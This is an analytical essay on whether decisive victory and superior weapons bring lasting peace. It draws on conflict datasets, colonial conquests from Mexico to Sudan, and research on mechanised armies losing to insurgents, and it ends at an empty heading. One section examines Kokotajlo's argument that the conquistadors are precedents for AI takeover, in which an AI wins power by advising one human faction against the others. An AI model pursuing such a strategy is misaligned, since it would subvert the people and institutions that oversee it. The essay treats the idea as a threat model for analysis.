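How victors treat the losers may matter more for lasting peace than whether the government or the rebels won. Kreutz found that at least five years of peace followed in 22 of 30 cases where victors brought former rebels into government, nearly the same rate as the 18 of 24 after peace agreements. Letting the losers form a political party, or even keep a militia, was also associated with stability. New rebellions were more common after victories than after agreements, so defeating one armed group may not deter others.

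### Which wars end in victory

Victories might be followed by longer peace because they come at the end of easier wars. In Kreutz's data, wars that ended in victory lasted around six months, while those that ended in agreement lasted almost five years. Only nine victories came after five or more years of fighting. Toft set a higher threshold for deaths, so the wars in her data were longer on average, but those that ended in settlements still lasted more than twice as long as those that ended in victories. A government that puts down a coup attempt in a week faces much less destruction and far fewer entrenched armed groups than one that has been through a long war.

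Far better weapons make a quick victory possible, and a short war may leave less to avenge. But many of the quick victories in these data were over movements too weak or too new to have much support. A conquered nation, by contrast, has a population that already thinks of itself as one people, and often has officers and officials who know how to organise.

The definitions of victory also make its record look better. Toft counted a victory only when one side acknowledged defeat and surrendered, so her victories already include some of the acceptance that Michael Howard thought a decisive war required. In the data used by both Kreutz and Caplan and Hoeffler, the loser had to be defeated, eliminated or ready to surrender. If an army drives its enemy into the hills and the fighting drops below 25 deaths a year, the war may be classed as low activity instead of a victory. Low activity made up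 43 per cent of Caplan and Hoeffler's cases and belongs to the group with the worst record. That group probably includes some wars that a general would say he had won.

Victories have also become rarer, which makes them harder to compare with settlements. Toft's working paper lists 12 victories among the 13 civil wars that ended in the 1940s but only 15 among the 38 that ended in the 1990s. Two-thirds of the negotiated settlements in her data date from the 1990s. Comparing victories with settlements therefore largely means comparing the Cold War with the decade after it. Survival analysis can adjust for the shorter time that recent settlements have had to fail, but it cannot by itself adjust for other differences between the two periods.

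Toft attributes the shift mainly to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers lost their reason to arm opposing sides and the United States came under pressure to stop other countries' wars. Fortna's 2009 conference paper, "Where Have All the Victories Gone?", examined the role of peacekeeping in the shift. A mission that separates two armies may save many lives, but it also prevents either from winning. However, peacekeepers are more likely to go where the two sides have reached a stalemate, so some of the wars they enter would have had no victor anyway.

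Eric Min's *Words of War* counts the days on which warring states negotiated over two centuries, and finds that they talked on 11 per cent of war-days before 1945 and 28 per cent afterward. Before 1945, talks usually began when the fighting had clearly turned in one side's favour, and they soon ended the war. Since then, Min argues, international institutions and outside governments have pushed states to talk regardless of how the fighting is going, and many more talks have failed. A clear military trend still makes talks more likely to succeed. In the 1974 war over Cyprus, for example, constant diplomacy achieved little until Turkey had taken a large amount of territory.

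Werner and Yuen found evidence that ceasefires made under outside pressure are more fragile. Such pressure may also leave a state that wins a crushing victory today less free to dictate terms than nineteenth-century victors were, and part of the case for imposed settlements comes from those victors' disputes.

### Missing leads and missing losers

None of these datasets records who had the better weapons. Scholars who control for strength often use the Composite Index of National Capability, as Min did, which combines population, steel production, energy use, military spending and numbers of soldiers. It measures size more than quality, so a small army with much better equipment can score below a large one it would easily destroy. Toft's data exclude wars in which the stronger side suffered less than 5 per cent of the deaths. She intended this rule to keep out massacres, but it could also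 exclude a campaign in which one side's weapons were so superior that it lost almost nobody.

Victors also choose when to impose terms. A state is more likely to dictate a settlement if it expects to be able to enforce it, so the long peace that follows may come from the victor's greater power rather than from the imposed terms. Because settlements are not assigned at random, as they would be in an experiment, the association Quackenbush and Venteicher found between imposed settlements and longer peace is weaker evidence that a victor who would otherwise have negotiated should dictate terms instead.

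The coding of wars and disputes is open to question. *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* found that more than 30 per cent of the 95 wars in the standard list needed a correction to at least one key item, such as who took part or who won. Gibler, Miller and Little, in *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, substantially changed about a third of the data on militarised disputes, including some outcomes and settlements. The team behind the original data reran two published studies and replied in *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset* that the corrections had changed few of the core findings. A more basic problem is that most datasets record whether states negotiated, but not whether they resolved the issue they were fighting over. *Does Force or Agreement Lead to Peace?* collected 416 negotiated settlements to fill that gap.

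Some defeated states disappear from the data, because a pair of states drops out when one of them ceases to exist. Peterson and Quackenbush point out that Germany and Japan leave their sample after the settlement imposed on them in 1945, so their results don't count the peace that followed. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Endings (MICend) Codebook, 1816-2014*, now give a separate code to confrontations that end because a state has left the international system, and another to defeats so bad that the country's leaders ask for an agreement. These are the cases most like a decisive victory, and leaving them out could bias the results in either direction. Including Germany and Japan would have lengthened the average peace after imposed terms, while including wars of resistance by conquered peoples would have shortened it. Data on disputes between states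 exclude such wars, which may appear in lists of civil wars, if at all, with nothing to connect them to the original conquest.

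## Conquest by better-armed powers before 1914

Histories of the European empires cover some of what data on disputes between states miss, because historians can follow a conquered population for decades or centuries after its defeat. The empires often governed with very few of their own people. In 1921 about 166,000 British people lived in India, roughly one for every 2,000 Indians. Superior weapons may explain how so few people could conquer a country, but not how they kept control of it.

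### Spanish America

In April 1519 the Spanish adventurer Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, 13 horses and a few cannon, intending to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people. His men had steel swords, horses and gunpowder, and the Aztecs had none of these. Cortés entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest, took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him. This worked for about half a year. Then Spanish troops massacred nobles and priests at a festival, the city rebelled, and the Aztecs drove the Spanish out, inflicting heavy losses.

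Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and a far larger army of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher writing in 2020, puts the allies at 80,000 to 200,000 and the defenders at 80,000 to 300,000. By those figures, at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. The city fell in August after an eleven-week siege. The historian Matthew Restall writes in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards were important but secondary.

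Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. It killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitláhuac, while the Spaniards were largely immune. According to *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* (2024), a historical review, 5 to 8 million people died within six months, out of perhaps 25 million. Historians dispute the size of the original population, and many put it much lower.

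Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Smallpox had probably reached it before him, killing the emperor and his heir and setting off a civil war between two surviving sons. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting at Cajamarca, seized him, and killed 2,000 to 3,000 of his attendants while losing almost none of his own men. He later executed Atahualpa and installed another member of the royal family, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler.

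Manco rebelled in 1536. His army, which most estimates put at 100,000 or more, besieged 190 Spaniards and several thousand native auxiliaries in the old capital, Cusco, for ten months. By then the Incas had begun to adapt. They used weighted cords to trip Spanish horses, and they destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books on the conquests, reports that they also captured horses and forced prisoners to make gunpowder. Manco still failed to retake the city, partly because other Andean peoples and some of his own relatives fought for the Spaniards. He withdrew to the forested mountains of Vilcabamba, where his successors held out until 1572.

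The alliances that won these wars often broke down soon afterward. In Guatemala the Kaqchikel Maya helped Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, against their K'iche' rivals, then rose against him. One of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led a second uprising from 1533 to 1535. Dyck reports that scholars now reject the idea of a decisive Spanish victory there, and that Restall considers the conquest as a whole incomplete throughout the sixteenth century. Spain's allies faced an acute version of the commitment problem. They had treaties with the Spaniards, but once the Aztecs had fallen they had no strong rival of Spain to turn to when the Spaniards broke their promises.

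Spanish rule survived these revolts partly because the Spaniards at first kept local nobles in office and claimed the tribute and labour that people had owed to the Aztecs. They also treated some groups, including the Tlaxcalans, better than the rest, and used native soldiers to put down native risings.

The native population also kept falling, which would have made rebellion hard to organise. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002), in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico*, estimate that an epidemic from 1545 to 1548 killed 5 to 15 million people, up to 80 per cent of the native population, and that another from 1576 to 1578 killed about half of those who remained. They suspect a native fever carried by rodents, and think that drought and forced labour made it worse. The cause was still unsettled when *Ancient viral genomes reveal introduction of human pathogenic viruses into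 Mexico* appeared in 2021. Mexico did not regain its pre-conquest population until the twentieth century.

### India and the rebellion of 1857

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, gained control of Bengal after the battle of Plassey in 1757. Its commander, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 men, two-thirds of them Indian, against around 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. But Clive had made a deal with Mir Jafar, one of the ruler's commanders, and much of the opposing army took no part in the fighting. The Company put Mir Jafar on the throne. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which helped pay for the conquest of much of the rest of India.

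The Company could not do this with British soldiers alone, so it trained and equipped Indians, known as sepoys, in the European manner. Its subjects therefore shared its main military advantage. By 1857 it had about 230,000 Indian soldiers and 45,000 British ones. That May, sepoys at Meerut mutinied, partly over rumours that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. They marched to Delhi and declared their support for the Mughal emperor. Most of the regular regiments of the Bengal Army mutinied or had to give up their weapons, and landholders and peasants rose across much of northern India.

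The British suppressed the rebellion by the middle of 1859. Their new rifles outranged the muskets that most rebels carried, and steamships and the telegraph helped them bring in more troops. But most of India did not join the revolt. The Company's armies in Madras and Bombay stayed largely loyal, most princes stayed neutral or sent help, and Sikhs, Gurkhas and Punjabi Muslims made up much of the force that retook Delhi. If those two armies had also mutinied, better rifles would probably not have saved the Company.

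The British then changed how they ruled. Their troops had executed large numbers of rebels and suspected rebels, often without trial. Yet in 1858 the Crown took over from the Company and promised to respect the princes' treaties, annex no more of their lands and leave religion alone. The princes went on governing about two-fifths of the subcontinent under British supervision. The army raised the British share of its soldiers in Bengal to about one in three, recruited more heavily from groups that had stayed loyal, and kept nearly all the artillery in British hands.

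No rising on the scale of 1857 followed in the 88 years before independence, although there was serious violence, including a rebellion in Malabar in 1921. This is one of the better examples of a durable imperial peace. Britain punished rebels, disarmed potential ones and made concessions to the elite at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the record which measure contributed most. The challenge that finally ended British rule came mainly from a mass political movement. Much of it was non-violent, and control of the artillery was of little use against people who refused to cooperate. The Second World War had also exhausted Britain.

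### Omdurman and the revolts in Sudan

Egypt conquered Sudan in the 1820s and ruled it for about sixty years. In 1881 a religious leader, Muhammad Ahmad, proclaimed himself the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect before the end of the world, and began a revolt. His followers destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men in 1883 and took Khartoum in 1885. Britain, which had occupied Egypt in the meantime, joined the Egyptians in invading Sudan in 1896 to retake it.

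The British general Herbert Kitchener fought the Mahdists outside their capital, Omdurman, on 2 September 1898. He had about 26,000 men, some two-thirds of them Egyptian or Sudanese, with artillery, Maxim machine guns and gunboats on the Nile. The Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had about 52,000, most of them with spears, swords or older rifles. They charged across open ground in daylight, and about 11,000 of them died, against 48 of Kitchener's men. The Khalifa escaped, but British-led troops killed him in November 1899, and no Mahdist army fought again.

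Omdurman may be the purest case of decisive technological superiority in this period, and it destroyed the Mahdist state. But small revolts, many in the Mahdi's name, broke out repeatedly over the next two decades. In 1908 a former Mahdist, Wad Habuba, killed a British official in the farming region south of Khartoum, and the government hanged him. Ali Dinar, the sultan of Darfur in the west, ruled almost independently until a British-led force overthrew him in 1916. In 1921 several thousand men attacked the government post at Nyala, in Darfur, and came close to taking it. In the south, the government was still fighting the Nuer, a cattle-herding people, at the end of the 1920s.

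None of these revolts threatened to expel the British. They were local, and the government could usually move troops against them one at a time. It also sought allies among its old enemies. During the First World War, when the Ottoman sultan called on Muslims to fight Britain, officials turned to the Mahdi's son, Abd al-Rahman, to keep his father's followers quiet. Abd al-Rahman became one of the richest and most influential men in the country. His cooperation probably did more than the memory of the machine guns to keep northern Sudan calm, though he might have been less willing to cooperate without that memory.

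### How long the conquests lasted

| Territory | Conquest | First large revolt | Years to revolt | Independence | Years to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | 1521 | 1540 | 19 | 1821 | 300 |
| Peru | 1533 | 1536 | 3 | 1821 | 288 |
| Bengal, later British India | 1757 | 1857 | 100 | 1947 | 190 |
| Sudan | 1898 | 1921 | 23 | 1956 | 58 |

Choosing the dates involved some judgement. The Mexican revolt, known as the Mixtón War, took place north-west of the old Aztec lands, and Bengal had smaller risings well before 1857. Sudan's first revolts came within a few years of Omdurman, and the revolt in the table broke out in a province the government had held only since 1916.

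An early revolt could still be followed by very long rule. Peru revolted three years after its conquest but stayed Spanish for almost three centuries. The greatest lead in weapons did not bring the longest rule, as Britain left Sudan 58 years after winning at Omdurman. Four cases cannot establish a pattern, and much of the difference in length of rule comes from when each empire fell. Spain lost its American colonies after Napoleon invaded Spain, and Britain left India and Sudan in the decade or so after 1945.

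Independence also did not always undo the conquest. In 1780 Túpac Amaru II, a descendant of the Incas, led a failed uprising in Peru in which perhaps 100,000 people died. People of Spanish descent led most of the successful independence movements forty years later, and they kept much of the land and power.

### Weapons, disease and local allies

The best-known argument that technology was important to these conquests is the historian Daniel Headrick's *The Tools of Empire* (1981). Headrick argued that nineteenth-century inventions made conquest cheap enough to attract governments that would not have attempted it before. Steamboats carried soldiers up rivers, and quinine protected them from malaria. Disease had helped Europeans conquer the Americas, but in tropical Africa malaria had killed so many of them that few went far inland. Breech-loading rifles and machine guns let small forces beat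 large ones, and railways and telegraph cables helped hold the new colonies together.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the international relations scholar J. C. Sharman disputes the importance of weapons in European expansion. He argues against the theory of the military revolution, which Kinkel's (2019) review describes as the idea that guns and new kinds of fortress, between 1450 and 1750, forced European rulers to build larger and better-trained armies and the bureaucracies to run them. Supporters of the theory think this gave Europeans a decisive advantage abroad, but Sharman argues that they had no general military superiority in those centuries. According to Arab News' *What We Are Reading Today*, he attributes their expansion to deference towards strong Asian and African states, disease in the Americas, and control of seas that the great land empires cared little about. The New York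 Journal of Books review adds that Pizarro had only a few cannon and basic muskets, and that most of the fighting was hand to hand.

Headrick and Sharman disagree less than they seem to, because Sharman's argument covers the period before about 1800 and Headrick's mostly the century after it. Plassey fits Sharman's account and Omdurman fits Headrick's. They do disagree over how much European rule ever rested on superior force, and Sharman plays down its role more than most historians would. In the Asian Review of Books's summary, he sees the West's victory as largely illusory. That view gives too little weight to three hundred years of Spanish rule in Mexico, and to the steel and horses at Cajamarca, where hand-to-hand fighting favoured the Spaniards.

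The political scientist Paul MacDonald offers a different explanation in *Networks of Domination* (2014), drawing mainly on British expansion in India and Africa. He argues that conquerors succeeded when they already had close trade or diplomatic ties with local elites and those elites were divided. Because of these ties, conquerors knew whom to approach and local leaders had some reason to trust their offers. Without them, an invader could win battles and then find nobody to govern through. Clive's deal with Mir Jafar is an example. The army at Omdurman needed few such deals to win, but the government set up afterward relied on them for decades.

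Better weapons may themselves attract allies, since elites may side with whoever looks likely to win, but the British invasion of Afghanistan suggests that weapons are not the only factor. The Company's army took Kabul in 1839 with little trouble and put its own candidate on the throne. He had few supporters, and when the British cut their subsidies to local chiefs, the chiefs turned against the British. In January 1842 about 4,500 soldiers and 12,000 servants and families tried to retreat to India, and nearly all of them died or were captured. In the same decade the Company conquered Sindh and the Punjab with much the same weapons. Weapons therefore cannot explain the different outcomes, although Afghanistan's mountains and its distance from India also hindered the invaders.

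Alliances were still less effective against a well-armed opponent. Ethiopia had bought modern rifles before it beat the Italians at Adwa in 1896, and Italy's deals with some Ethiopian nobles did not prevent the defeat.

### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

In his post "Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover", Kokotajlo disputes some researchers' claim that an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. He argues that the conquistadors took whole regions with a tiny share of the world's resources, little knowledge of their targets and a real but modest lead in technology. He also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513 without help from disease, usually with about a thousand men, against enemies who sometimes had more cannon than he did.

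Kokotajlo guessed that the Spaniards and Portuguese won because they had dealt with unfamiliar peoples before and their opponents had not. He thought an AI might similarly win by advising one human faction against the others, without needing a robot army.

Many of the replies were about disease. One critic cited estimates that smallpox had killed 60 to 90 per cent of the Incas, and argued that a society cannot function after losing that many people. Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards faced odds of a thousand to one or worse, so even if 90 per cent of the Incas had died, the Spaniards would still have been vastly outnumbered. The two disagree over whether a state's power falls in proportion to its population or much faster. The critic is probably right that it falls faster, because an epidemic can kill commanders and officials and start a fight over the throne.

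In Mexico, however, the timing supports Kokotajlo's argument. Smallpox struck after Cortés had already taken Moctezuma hostage, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Estimates of the deaths in that first epidemic range from a fifth to a third of the population, and the worst losses came a generation later. Disease therefore seems to explain Spain's hold on Mexico better than the fall of Tenochtitlan. It helped the invasion itself more in Peru than in Mexico.

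A more serious difficulty is that the two sides were of roughly similar size in the final siege, so Cortés did not beat the Aztecs at a thousand to one. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo moved towards this view. He described conquest as a way of persuading people to obey, in which a claimant wins a fight, gains allies from it and uses them in the next one. He also expects people to back whichever claimant they think others will back. His account is close to MacDonald's argument but gives more weight to the early victories. It makes takeover by a small group more plausible when the target is already divided, and less plausible when its members would rather unite against the newcomer.

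Kokotajlo also thought that failed expeditions were few, which would make luck an unlikely explanation. But the histories that Dyck reviews include several failures. Alvarado set out to seize the north of the Inca empire in 1534, lost many of his people in the Andean snow, and found that a rival Spaniard had arrived first. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela for less than thirty years. Kokotajlo mentions perhaps a dozen parties that wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. These failures had more to do with terrain and rivals than with native armies, so they weaken his argument only a little.

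The three cases differ widely as precedents for lasting control. Cortés and Pizarro needed the Spanish state, decades of further war and a catastrophic fall in population to make their conquests secure. Portugal kept Goa, one of Afonso's ports, for about 450 years, until 1961. It could hold the port that long because it could supply it by sea and had comparatively little to defend, since it made no attempt to rule the interior of India.

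### Conquest by destruction and displacement

Some conquerors ended armed resistance almost completely by killing or expelling the people who might have resisted, or by bringing in settlers who came to outnumber them.

Germany claimed South West Africa, now Namibia, in 1884. In January 1904 the Herero, who were losing their land and cattle to settlers, rebelled and killed more than a hundred Germans. General Lothar von Trotha defeated them at the Waterberg plateau in August, drove the survivors into the desert and posted soldiers to keep them from the water. In October he ordered his troops to shoot any Herero man they found inside the colony and to drive the women and children back into the desert by firing at them. The German government withdrew the order in December, and the army then held survivors in labour camps, where thousands more died. The Nama, who had rebelled in October, suffered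 the same treatment. Common estimates are that 65,000 of 80,000 Herero and 10,000 of 20,000 Nama had died by 1908, though nobody had counted either people beforehand.

Weapons made these killings easier, but the desert, hunger and disease caused most of the deaths. Even then resistance did not stop entirely. In 1922 the Bondelswarts, a Nama community, defied the South African government that had replaced the Germans, and troops killed about a hundred of them.

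On the North American frontier, the change in population was decisive. The United States had about 5 million people in 1800 and 76 million in 1900. Over the same century, the Native American population within its present borders fell from perhaps 600,000 to under 250,000, mostly through disease, hunger, forced removal and war. In 1838 the army marched about 16,000 Cherokee west from their homes in the south-east, and some 4,000 died.

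The better-armed side did not always win on this frontier. Between 1866 and 1868 the Lakota, under Red Cloud, forced the army to abandon its forts along a road through their hunting grounds, and in 1876 the Lakota and their allies destroyed much of George Custer's regiment at the Little Bighorn. But the Lakota could not replace their losses, railways kept bringing settlers, and hunters were wiping out the bison the Lakota lived on. Within about a year of the battle, most of the Lakota had surrendered or fled to Canada. In December 1890 soldiers killed at least 150 Lakota, many of them women and children, at Wounded Knee. There was no large-scale fighting on the Plains after that.

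Measured by years without large-scale violence, these are among the most durable outcomes in the history of conquest. Calling them peace is misleading because, as at Carthage, hardly anyone was left to fight. This measure also treats the killing as part of the preceding war, so a victor who kills more of the losers can appear to have made a better peace. Comparisons of how long imposed settlements lasted should therefore account for the share of the defeated population that survived and remained in the territory. The same caution applies less strongly to Mexico after its epidemics, although the Spaniards needed native labour and did not want to lose it.

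Descendants of the conquered have often continued to dispute the result through legal and political means. In 1980 the United States Supreme Court upheld an award of about $106 million to the Sioux, the larger nation to which the Lakota belong, for the government's seizure of the Black Hills in 1877. The tribes refused the money because they wanted the land. In 2021 Germany acknowledged the killing of the Herero and Nama as genocide and offered Namibia €1.1 billion in aid over thirty years. Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected the deal, saying that the two governments had negotiated it without them.

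## Why stronger armies stopped beating insurgents

Nineteenth-century colonial armies usually beat the guerrillas who fought on after the main battles. Such victories became much less common in the twentieth century, even though the strongest armies were better equipped than ever.

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, measured the change across 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Each caused at least 1,000 battle deaths and involved rebels who avoided open battle where they could and tried to win over part of the population. Great powers won 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterward. Other states' win rate fell from 80 to 33 per cent, so the decline was not limited to great powers.

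Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, found a similar trend among asymmetric conflicts of all kinds. Strong powers won 88 per cent of them in the first half of the nineteenth century and 49 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its other commitments, and counted a conflict as asymmetric if that figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

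Fewer victories do not necessarily mean less peace, because Lyall and Wilson count a war as a failure if the state made any political concession to the rebels. By this measure, Colombia's government failed against the M-19 guerrillas, even though it ended their insurgency by letting them become a legal party in exchange for laying down their arms. Arreguín-Toft likewise counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. However, both lists probably miss some early conflicts. Lyall and Wilson think they undercounted insurgencies before 1900, especially those in which the state wiped out the rebels and their society, and adding these would make the decline in victories look steeper.

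Even successful campaigns have often been slow. According to an Army Times excerpt from *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021), Britain needed twelve years to defeat a small, isolated and unpopular communist army in Malaya. The United States spent twelve years and more than $4 billion helping El Salvador's government against its rebels, without achieving a military victory.

### The identification problem

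Lyall and Wilson trace the decline to what they call the identification problem, the difficulty of telling insurgents from civilians. An insurgent who has hidden his rifle looks like any other farmer. His neighbours often know he is an insurgent, but the army usually does not, and better rifles or faster vehicles do not help it find out.

Insurgents kill informers, so neighbours have reason to talk only if they believe the soldiers will still be nearby next month and will act sensibly on the information. How much an army learns therefore depends on how often its soldiers meet local people, whether they can speak to them, and how long they seem likely to stay.

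A hypothetical example shows why this knowledge matters. Suppose a district has 1,000 people, 20 of them insurgents. Soldiers who know little about the district detain 16 of the insurgents, but also one civilian in ten, which makes 98 wrongful arrests. If every fifth wrongful arrest produces a new insurgent, the insurgents lose 16 members and gain about 20. With good local sources, the soldiers might detain the same 16 insurgents but only one civilian in a hundred, and create about two recruits. In this example, better information turns a losing campaign into a winning one with the same weapons. More destructive weapons may make things worse if each mistake then kills someone.

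Anger is only part of the reason mistakes create recruits. If soldiers are as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty, staying out of the insurgency no longer keeps anyone safe, and joining it at least offers some protection. Insurgents know this and sometimes attack in places they do not yet control, hoping the army will overreact.

Nineteenth-century armies were better informed than later ones largely because they bought, requisitioned or stole food and fodder wherever they were fighting. Soldiers, most of them infantry, dealt with villagers constantly and learned their languages and feuds. These armies were often brutal, but they had a fair idea of whom to punish and whom to recruit, and many raised local forces to fight for them.

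Mechanisation broke this connection. Lyall and Wilson date the change to the battle of Cambrai in November 1917, where the British combined tanks, aircraft and artillery to break through German lines. Villages can't supply tanks with fuel or spare parts, so a mechanised army brings its supplies from home. Many of its soldiers drive, repair or guard vehicles, and they live together on large bases. They can cross a wide area quickly, but they don't stay long in any one place. Railways had already had a milder effect. Colonial armies that used them between 1871 and 1917 did somewhat worse than those that lived off the land, although the difference was only marginally significant.

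States have nevertheless kept mechanising their armies. Lyall and Wilson attribute this partly to industrial countries building forces to fight one another, and partly to a shared belief that a modern army needs tanks. Afghanistan, Angola, Algeria and Yemen, whose main threats were internal, became at least as mechanised as Russia, Britain, Germany and the United States. Armour also protects soldiers, which matters to governments that have to explain casualties.

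### Two American divisions in northern Iraq

To test whether vehicles cut soldiers off from information, Lyall and Wilson compared two neighbouring US Army divisions in the first year after the invasion of Iraq. The 4th Infantry Division was the most heavily mechanised unit in the army, while the 101st Airborne Division had few vehicles, most of them unarmoured.

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry |
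|---|---|---|
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Patrols a day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |
| Arrests a day | 11 | 33 |
| Insurgent attacks a day | 5 | Highest known rate of any US division |
| Soldiers killed | 84 | 34 |

The patrol figure for the 4th Infantry covers a task force of 35,000 soldiers built around the division, so the 101st, with 20,000, sent out more than twice as many patrols per soldier. The 101st also gave out the number of an anonymous tip line. Local people gave no tips in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January 2004.

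The 4th Infantry relied on armoured shows of force and on mass arrests. The army's inspector general found that the division was "grabbing whole villages" because soldiers could not tell who mattered. A Defense Department official estimated that 80 per cent of the prisoners taken by its artillery brigade had been in the wrong place at the wrong time.

Lyall and Wilson call the comparison suggestive, and there is good reason for caution. The 4th Infantry had to control Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's home region, while the 101st's area included many Kurds, who had little wish for the old government to return. Much of the evidence comes from the 101st's own records, and one of the two researchers had been a division's chief of plans in Iraq. The town of Sharqat is a slightly fairer test because a river divided it between the two divisions. The western half, where the 4th Infantry's vehicles passed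 through only occasionally, became more lawless, and the mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the whole town.

The 101st suffered more than twice as many deaths in getting its better information. Its success also did not last. Tips fell towards the end of its tour because Iraqis expected it to leave and did not trust the unit that would replace it. In November 2004, months after the division went home, insurgents overran much of Mosul, the largest city in its former area.

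### How much machines explain

Lyall and Wilson estimated that, in wars since 1918, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies cut a state's chance of winning by about half, holding several other features of the wars constant. The likely range for that reduction is wide, from 7 to 89 per cent. States that used more than 25 helicopters also won less often. Since 1945, they won 4 of 32 wars, against 41 of 103 for other states, though governments may send helicopters mainly to wars going badly.

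Lyall and Wilson still found a link between mechanisation and defeat after allowing for differences between decades, which makes it less likely that the link merely reflects other changes over the century. But they measured the mechanisation of a state's whole army in the year before the war, not of the units it sent, so they cannot distinguish a tank brigade from a light infantry battalion of the same army.

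Other factors mattered at least as much. Rebels with both foreign aid and a refuge across the border cut the state's estimated chance of victory by 87 per cent, compared with rebels who had neither. Being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 per cent. The likely ranges around some such estimates included reductions of more than 100 per cent, which is impossible, so the exact sizes are not very reliable. Surprisingly, mountains made no significant difference. Overall national power helped states win before 1918 but showed no clear effect afterward.

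*Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no relationship between how mechanised an army was and how many civilians its government killed from 1989 to 2016, though one might expect more of these deaths if mechanised armies were hitting the wrong people. Rebels, however, killed more civilians where the army was more mechanised. Mehrl takes this to mean that vehicles make soldiers better at fighting but worse at gathering information. Rebels who cannot face the army may instead attack suspected informers, whom soldiers based far away cannot protect.

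These results support Lyall and Wilson's claim that mechanised armies leave people exposed, but not the idea that such armies kill especially indiscriminately. They do not rule out other kinds of mistake, because most of the harm that Lyall and Wilson describe in the 4th Infantry's area came from arrests, raids and armoured patrols forcing their way through traffic, which a count of deaths does not include.

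### Stakes, strategy and political conditions

The political scientist Andrew Mack offered an earlier explanation in "Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars" (1975). A weak people fighting an invader may be fighting for its survival, while the invader is not. Mack argued that the greater the gap in power, the less the stronger side needs to win. Delays and setbacks then wear down its public, or give rival members of its elite a reason to oppose the war, until the government withdraws without having lost on the battlefield. Vietnam was Mack's main example. Algeria also fits, since the rebels were no match for the French army but helped turn French politics against the war.

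Arreguín-Toft raises three objections to Mack's theory. Strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did when it decided that it had to defeat two tiny Boer republics to control the Cape and keep India safe. The theory also does not explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on. And if a gap in power makes the stronger side careless, it should have done so in 1850 as well as in 1970. This last objection is the most damaging, although Mack's argument could survive it if voters gained more say over war between those dates. Lyall and Wilson found that more democratic states did worse, but only after 1945, and stable democracies did not differ noticeably from other states.

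Arreguín-Toft's own theory is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same strategic approach. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's forces, and an indirect one aims to break its will. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, usually by attacking civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When the approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 per cent. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years against 2.7, which gave the stronger side's public more time to tire of them.

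After 1945, the United States, its European allies and the Soviet Union all prepared for a tank war against one another, while rebels in Asia and elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's long guerrilla campaign in China. Wars in which the two sides' strategies were mismatched therefore became more common, rising from 6 per cent of asymmetric conflicts in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. But this increase is too small to explain much of the decline in strong powers' victories. If the strong side had always won 76 per cent of matched wars and 37 per cent of mismatched ones, the extra mismatches would have lowered its overall win rate by only about 6 percentage points, but the rate fell by 39. Strong powers must also have become worse at winning wars of the same type.

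It is also difficult to judge who won a guerrilla war. In the 2005 book that grew out of the article, Arreguín-Toft treated the American campaign in Afghanistan as a war won within months, but the Taliban returned to power in 2021.

MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, points to changed political conditions, including decolonisation and outside support for rebels, and doubts that the cause lies in either the armies or the insurgents. No foreign government sent weapons to the Sudanese who rebelled after Omdurman, and few people in Europe thought Britain was obliged to leave. By the 1950s a rebel movement could often get arms from a superpower or a newly independent neighbour, and could expect many governments to regard its cause as legitimate. A colonial power that had already begun to leave other territories would also have had trouble persuading local allies that it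 would stay.

Lyall and Wilson's figures for foreign aid and occupation fit MacDonald's explanation well. But they still found an effect of mechanisation after controlling for both, so MacDonald's explanation probably does not replace theirs. The effects are hard to separate with only 286 wars, because tanks, nationalism, foreign patrons and the end of empire all spread in the same few decades. MacDonald's explanation also applies more directly to empires than to states fighting their own citizens, whose record declined just as much.

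### Whether heavy violence works

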